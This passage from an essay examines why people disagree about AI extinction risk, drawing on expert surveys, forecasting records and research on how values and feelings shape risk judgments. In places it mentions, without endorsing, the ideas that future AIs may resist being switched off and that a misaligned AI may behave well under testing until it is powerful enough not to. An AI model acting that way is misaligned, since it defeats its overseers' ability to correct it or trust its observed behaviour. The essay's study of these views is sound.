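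### Tools, agents and moral patients

Severin Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), comes closer to measuring values because it included a question about the moral status of AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and got 111 responses. Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

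Their answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that humans can always switch them off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group generally wanted developers to build AGI sooner. The table gives average ratings for some of the statements.

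| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some AIs, now or in the future, may be moral patients | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Fifty-seven percent of participants agreed that some AIs may be moral patients. This belief had little correlation with the others, including the belief that AI is dangerous.

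Safety researchers were the most willing to care about AIs, though they should have been the least willing if fear of AI came from caring only about humans. This fits what Yudkowsky and Soares say about themselves. But safety researchers made up under a tenth of the sample, and their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only about seven of them answered these questions. If one of the seven had answered 1 instead of 5, the average of 4.29 would have fallen to 3.71. Most of the safety researchers also came from the Cambridge fellowship in which Field carried out the survey.

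The statement about moral patients also combines a factual question with a moral one. A person might reject it because he thinks machines will never feel anything, or because he thinks their feelings wouldn't matter. Someone who accepts it can still put humans first, as most people who care about animals do. Field didn't ask the question that divided Musk and Page, which was whether human extinction would be bad if happy AIs survived.

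Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with AI safety research than from rejecting its premises. About 63% of participants had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

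These figures can't establish that knowledge causes concern, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Some of the correlations are also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, for example, had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

Field directly tested whether reading changes opinions by giving participants one of four short passages. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news story. Opinions hardly changed. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the eight-week collaboration read for far longer, understood the arguments and remained sceptical.

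### Chalmers's five disagreements

In May 2026, Alex Chalmers wrote in the Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* that "most AI debates aren't really about evidence." Nobody has seen a superintelligence or a fully automated economy, so the evidence leaves the conclusion open. Chalmers thinks people fill the gap with philosophy, political instinct or group loyalty, and lists five questions on which they disagree.

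1. Could language models be conscious? Some people judge by what a system does, while others think consciousness depends on being alive.
2. Should governments act before harm appears, or learn by trial and error?
3. Does capability bring good values with it, or can intelligence serve any goal?
4. Can language models discover new explanations, or only recombine old ones?
5. Will AI replace workers or make them more productive?

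Only the second is mainly about what people ought to do, and even that depends largely on whether they would get a chance to correct their mistakes, which LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about. The other four are about what AI is or will do. Chalmers therefore agrees with Koçak and colleagues more than their wording suggests. Many of the questions that Chalmers calls philosophical would count as causal or forecast disagreements in the podcast study. Both also find that disputes about present facts play a small part.

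Koçak and colleagues expect evidence to settle many disagreements about forecasts, and research to narrow disagreements about causes. The third question on Chalmers's list is harder to settle this way, because good behavior during testing fits two opposing theories. Harry Law of the Cosmos Institute argues that a model can't predict what people will write about right and wrong without absorbing some of their values, and good behavior would support his theory. It wouldn't reassure Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect even a misaligned AI to behave well until it is powerful enough not to need to.

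There is now evidence on the fourth question, whether AI can discover new knowledge. The physicist David Deutsch had argued that language models can rearrange what people have written but can't make the bold guesses that lead to new knowledge. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty until about 2054 (cited in Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. A follower of Deutsch can still say that such proofs extend existing lines of research, but that claim is much narrower than the claim that machines can't discover anything.

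### Who forecast AI progress best

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of predictions about AI progress with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

Todd expected faster AI progress than most forecasters did, but he also underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September of that year. He had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem by the end of 2027. Most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment yet.

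Most of the sceptics in the eight-week collaboration were superforecasters who expected the world to change slowly. Todd's scores are a reason to trust that assumption less when the subject is AI, but they don't show that the sceptics' 0.12% was too low. Test scores and revenue are very different from extinction, and the sceptics already expected very capable AI by 2100. They also doubted that an AI could easily kill everyone and thought society would respond to the danger, and Todd's scores aren't evidence for or against either belief.

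People who expected the fastest progress overestimated it. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI automating its own development and becoming superintelligent in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. Todd puts it at 70% to 90%. On any of these figures, progress has been slower than in the scenario but much closer to it than to what superforecasters expected.

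### When a forecast becomes an identity

Evidence of this sort should narrow a disagreement about forecasts, as long as people's views depend on their forecasts. Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements now based on forecasts and causes could become conflicts of identity and value, which new evidence would do much less to resolve. They don't measure whether this is happening, though people were already using "doomer" and "accelerationist" as insults when Field wrote up his survey.

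Chalmers noticed that people's answers to logically separate questions tend to go together. For example, people who want governments to act early usually also think that intelligence can serve any goal. Chalmers attributes the pattern to temperament, such as whether a person trusts formal argument or accumulated practice. A shared temperament could make people resist evidence on one question because of their views on the others, but having read the same work would produce similar clusters.

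Another hint comes from the eight-week collaboration, where one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks participants would be more likely to take such a change as a sign that their peers had learned something important than to follow them out of conformity.

A better test would be to follow people who no longer believe the reasons they gave. Suppose a man opposed a pause on AI in 2024 because he thought superintelligence was a century away, then concluded from the results of 2026 that it might be close. If the forecast was his real reason, he should now be more open to a pause. If he still opposes one, and begins to say that it wouldn't matter much if machines took over, his disagreement with supporters of a pause has shifted from forecasts to values.

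## How values may sway estimates of probability

If someone stops believing the forecast behind his opinion but keeps the opinion, he probably had another reason for it all along, perhaps without knowing it. Someone who loves technology may notice flaws in pessimistic arguments sooner than flaws in optimistic ones. He can then argue sincerely for optimism using only facts and forecasts, and a study that sorts arguments by their premises would find no values in his argument. Psychologists have tested this kind of influence on people's views of nuclear power, nanotechnology and food preservatives, but have done much less to test it on estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone.

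### Liking a technology and fearing it less

Very dangerous technologies that remain in use tend to be useful, because people ban or abandon those that aren't. Yet people usually rate the technologies they consider most beneficial as the least risky. In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that people who liked an activity judged its benefits high and its risks low, while people who disliked it did the opposite. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues proposed that people infer both the risks and the benefits of a thing from a general good or bad feeling about it, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic.

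If people fall back on feelings to save effort, they should do so more when they are rushed. Finucane and colleagues asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, and gave about half of them only 5.2 seconds for each rating. The average correlation between risk and benefit across students was −0.37 for the rushed students and −0.12 for the rest. Within each student's own ratings, the gap was smaller (−0.45 against −0.33) and of borderline statistical significance.

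In their second, more informative experiment, they gave 213 students in Oregon short passages about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each student read only about risks or only about benefits. After a passage on the good safety record of nuclear power, the average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and the rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage didn't mention any benefits. But half of the passages didn't change even the rating they were meant to change. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time and the opposite way 23% of the time.

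Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows how much people changed the rating that their passage didn't discuss.

| What the passage described | Rating it didn't discuss | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | −0.62 |
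| Low benefit | Risk | −0.14 |

Three of the four results fit the theory, but telling people that a technology was of little use didn't make them think it more dangerous.

The replication shows that the effect is real, but not that feelings cause it. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may take "risky" to mean "bad". Some may also have sensibly inferred that an industry that runs its plants safely is probably competent in other ways. A shift of about a point on a ten-point scale can't be converted into percentage points of extinction risk. In the eight-week collaboration, the estimates of the sceptics and the concerned differed by a factor of more than 150, and the effect is unlikely to explain that gap.

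Yudkowsky is an exception to the pattern because he rates both the risk and the potential benefit of superintelligence very high. He expects it to kill everyone if people build it soon, but he also thinks nothing else could take humanity to other galaxies.

### Fitting in with a group

The legal scholar Dan Kahan thinks people also adjust their beliefs about danger to suit the way of life they and their friends approve of. He calls this cultural cognition. On his account, someone who admires business finds it uncomfortable to believe that an industry is poisoning people, because that would justify restricting it, while someone who resents business accepts the claim easily.

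Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested this on a technology that most people knew nothing about. They sorted 1,862 American adults using two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and one from individualist to communitarian. About 1,500 read only a definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on its possible benefits and one on its possible risks. Everyone then said whether the risks would outweigh the benefits.

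Those who had read the extra paragraphs of balanced information divided along cultural lines, rather than agreeing more than the others did. Hierarchical and individualist readers leaned towards the benefits, while egalitarian and communitarian readers leaned towards the risks.

This result has an important limitation for AI because whether risks outweigh benefits is partly a question of value. Two readers could agree on the chance that nanotechnology would make spying easier and still answer differently because one cared more about privacy. Past experience, rather than a wish to fit in, could also explain some of the division. For example, a woman who grew up beside a polluted river has reason to expect manufacturers to be careless.

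Kahan later made the bolder claim that people who are good with numbers use their skill to defend their group's beliefs. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, he and his colleagues gave people a tricky table of results. Numerate people read the table more accurately than others when it was about a skin cream, but when the same figures were about a gun ban, answers split by politics, and being numerate didn't reduce the split.

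This claim has not replicated well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, did not find the effect in a large American sample, and *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists four other studies that didn't find it either. Kahan objected that an earlier failed replication differed from his study in size and design, according to correspondence published in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018). The more basic idea that politics biases reasoning has better support. *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* reports that people did reason in a politically biased way, but that numerate people were no more biased than others.

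If Kahan's bolder claim were right, the smartest AI researchers might be the most stubborn partisans. The failed replications remove that reason to distrust experts in particular, but they don't show that experts' estimates are unaffected by their values.

### Choosing jobs and companions

Values can also influence a person's estimate of risk without any faulty reasoning. Suppose two graduates know equally little about AI. One loves building things and joins an AI company, where she hears a new reason for optimism every week. The other cares most about preventing harm and joins a safety institute, where he hears a new reason for alarm just as often. Each adjusts sensibly to what they hear, and after five years their estimates of the risk are far apart.

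People's existing beliefs also affect where they choose to work. Imagine 1,000 engineers whose estimates of the probability of catastrophe are spread evenly from 0% to 50%. If everyone above 20% refuses to work for an AI company, the 400 who are willing would average 10%, and the 600 who refuse would average 35%. A visitor to the company might conclude that working closely with AI reassures people, even though nobody has changed their mind.

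Kahan and colleagues found something similar with nanotechnology. Earlier polls had shown that the people who knew most about it liked it best, which suggested that knowledge made people favorable. The new data suggested that knowledge wasn't the cause, because people with individualist values were more inclined both to read about nanotechnology and to approve of it. Knowledge also may not be the cause of the opposite pattern that Field found among AI experts.

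*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of 89 people who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard, shows how strong the sorting can be. Before the event, their median estimate of existential risk was in the range of 40% to 60%, whereas the median among AI researchers in a large 2023 survey was 5%. The event raised the audience's average estimate from 50.5% to 56.9%, a small change compared with the difference between the audience and the researchers.

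### Surveys of values and attitudes to AI

In *Conditional Values*, the largest recent study of values and AI, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analyzed World Values Survey data from 40,960 members of the public in 24 countries. Of the 33,803 who said whether AI was good or bad for humanity, about 57% chose good. The best predictor of their answer was whether they thought science and technology were making the world better. In most of the groups studied, people who were one standard deviation more optimistic about science were 5 to 17 percentage points more likely to call AI good.

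People's broader outlooks had little to do with whether they called AI good. Flanders and Nungsari divided people into 11 groups by their values and social position, without using their views on AI. The share who called AI good ranged from 49% among religious social traditionalists to 62% among secular individualists, but group membership explained only 0.7% of the variation in answers. Religion wasn't consistently linked to lower approval. The four countries in the most religious and traditional cluster (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco) had the highest average approval, at 66%.

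Beliefs about the end of the world seem to matter more directly. Matthew Billet and his colleagues surveyed 1,409 American adults from six religious and nonreligious groups, as Petrova (2026) describes in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*. Nearly a third expected the world to end in their lifetime. Each participant then considered one of five kinds of global risk. People who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, judged these risks to be more severe. Those who expected God to bring it about were less willing to support extreme measures to prevent it. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for conservatism and religious fundamentalism. But only about a fifth of the participants considered technological risks, which included unregulated AI, so the pattern may not hold for AI in particular.

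The connection with politics is less consistent. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* reports that in a German sample, people with more authoritarian right-wing views had more negative attitudes to ChatGPT, and people with negative attitudes were more likely to see it as a danger to humanity. Yet people with these political views were also more likely to consider it a useful learning tool.

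Findings about the public may not apply to experts. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports both groups' views on AI that might have experiences of its own. Members of the public who were more religious tended to support regulating or banning such systems, while AI researchers who were more religious tended to want governments to encourage them.

None of these results links people's values to the probability of extinction they give. Views on whether AI is good for humanity, how severe a risk is, and whether governments should ban something depend partly on values, so they would correlate somewhat with values even if values didn't influence anyone's forecasts.

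### Explaining away the other side

People on each side of the debate have attributed the other side's estimates to psychology. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the best single explanation for differences over AI risk is that some people see AIs as "them" and others see them as "us". He argues that evolution has given people a habit of favoring their own kind and distrusting rivals. Future AIs will have values and ways of thinking unlike ours, he says, but ours also differ from those of our distant ancestors, and few people regard that as a catastrophe.

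Some evidence from the public fits the idea that people fear AIs as outsiders. In the World Values Survey data, people who were hostile to immigrants and to other races and religions were among the least favorable to AI, at 51%, though the most open and cosmopolitan group was only three points higher. But the few safety researchers in Field's survey were the most willing to grant that AIs might be moral patients, which would be surprising if they feared AIs as outsiders.

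Hanson's comparison also assumes that AIs will be something people can be prejudiced against. Someone who expects mindless machinery to spread across the planet isn't prejudiced against it, any more than people are prejudiced against a flood. Even if AIs have minds, those minds could differ from ours much more than any two human tribes differ from each other.

Sigal Samuel offers a different diagnosis in the Vox article *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*. She compares the dispute to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, but never both at once. In her view, Yudkowsky and Soares offer a package of assumptions, methods, predictions and values so tightly connected that a faulty part is hard to notice. She says the same of people who consider AI a normal technology. Her criticism is therefore fairer than the headline suggests, but it is a reason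 to check each part and doesn't show which parts are wrong. Yudkowsky's history counts against the idea that his values produced his forecast, because he wanted to speed up the development of superintelligence until he changed his mind about what it would do.

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that predictions of an AI apocalypse resemble religious ones and should lose some credibility for it, though its writer isn't sure how much. The long record of failed prophecies is a good reason to demand evidence. But it is a poor measure of the danger, because no one would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction.

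*dreaming of the end of the world* (2024), on an Oxford ethics blog, proposes judging whether people sincerely believe predictions of catastrophe by how they behave. In a 2012 poll, 8% of people worldwide named that December as the date of the apocalypse, but few seem to have taken out large loans, even though they would not have expected to repay them. Climate scientists, by contrast, gather evidence and act as though they believe what they say. Many people who fear AI have changed careers because of it, so by this test they are sincere, though they could still be wrong.

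Critics often accuse optimists of believing what protects their salaries and investments. Andreessen would lose money if governments halted AI, and an engineer with shares in an AI company has reason to hope the danger is small. People who warn about AI also have interests. Some run institutes that depend on donors who share their fears, and some sell books.

### When a motive is a reason for doubt

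A value's influence on a belief makes the belief suspect only if the person would have held it even if it were false. A mother's love for her son can make her a better judge of his health, since she may notice his fever before anyone else does but wouldn't find one in a healthy child. The same love makes her a worse judge of his singing, because she might well admire his voice however badly he sang.

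A belief that comes from someone's values rather than from evidence may still be true, but their word is weak evidence for it. Suppose a woman puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. A researcher then warns her of disaster. She thinks he would be three times as likely to give this warning if disaster were coming as if it weren't, so her odds rise to 3 to 4, or about 43%. An equally credible optimist then reassures her, which divides her odds by three and returns her estimate to 20%.

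She then learns that each would have said the same thing whatever the truth was. She should ignore both, and her estimate stays at 20%. If she discounts only the pessimist, the optimist's reassurance lowers her estimate to about 8% (odds of 1 to 12). If she discounts only the optimist, her estimate rises to 43%. People can therefore easily reach the answer they prefer by examining the motives of only one side, and this may be one of the most common ways that values affect estimates.

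The two charges fully cancel only if both sides were equally credible to begin with. Statements that people make against their own interests also deserve more weight. Christiano sits on the board of the foundation attached to OpenAI, yet he has compared the risk of an AI takeover to a coin flip. Critics who see such warnings as advertising for AI companies would dispute that this is against his interest.

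Motives matter less when a person offers an argument that others can check. If an investor points out a gap in Yudkowsky's reasoning, the gap is there whatever the investor owns. But few people can check every step of a long argument about machines that don't exist yet, and motives also affect which arguments get made. If many clever people spend years looking for reasons to be optimistic about AI, they will find some that sound convincing even if the optimism is wrong.

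### When beliefs about risk change values

Beliefs about risk can also influence values. In the experiments on the affect heuristic, people who read that a technology was risky thought less of its benefits. Someone who becomes convinced that AI is dangerous may likewise see less good in the medicine or wealth it could bring.

Billet says in UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* that dread of a climate apocalypse makes young people less inclined to have children. He also told DW that people who expect a utopia after the apocalypse, and expect to help bring it about, can tolerate threats that distress others.

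People also make peace with what they think they can't prevent. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference, and the usual example is the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A person who concludes that no one can stop AI from taking over might start to see the takeover as humanity's finest achievement. Musk's post in October 2026 about success for a "biological bootloader" would fit, if his readers were right that he had come round to Page's view. The engineers Kulveit describes, who ease their conscience by deciding that replacement wouldn't be so bad, would fit too.

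A change in values can make a person look more optimistic than she is. If she comes to accept some of the futures she used to count as catastrophes, her p(doom) will fall. Her colleagues may take this as a sign that the danger has receded, even though her forecast of what will happen is the same as before.
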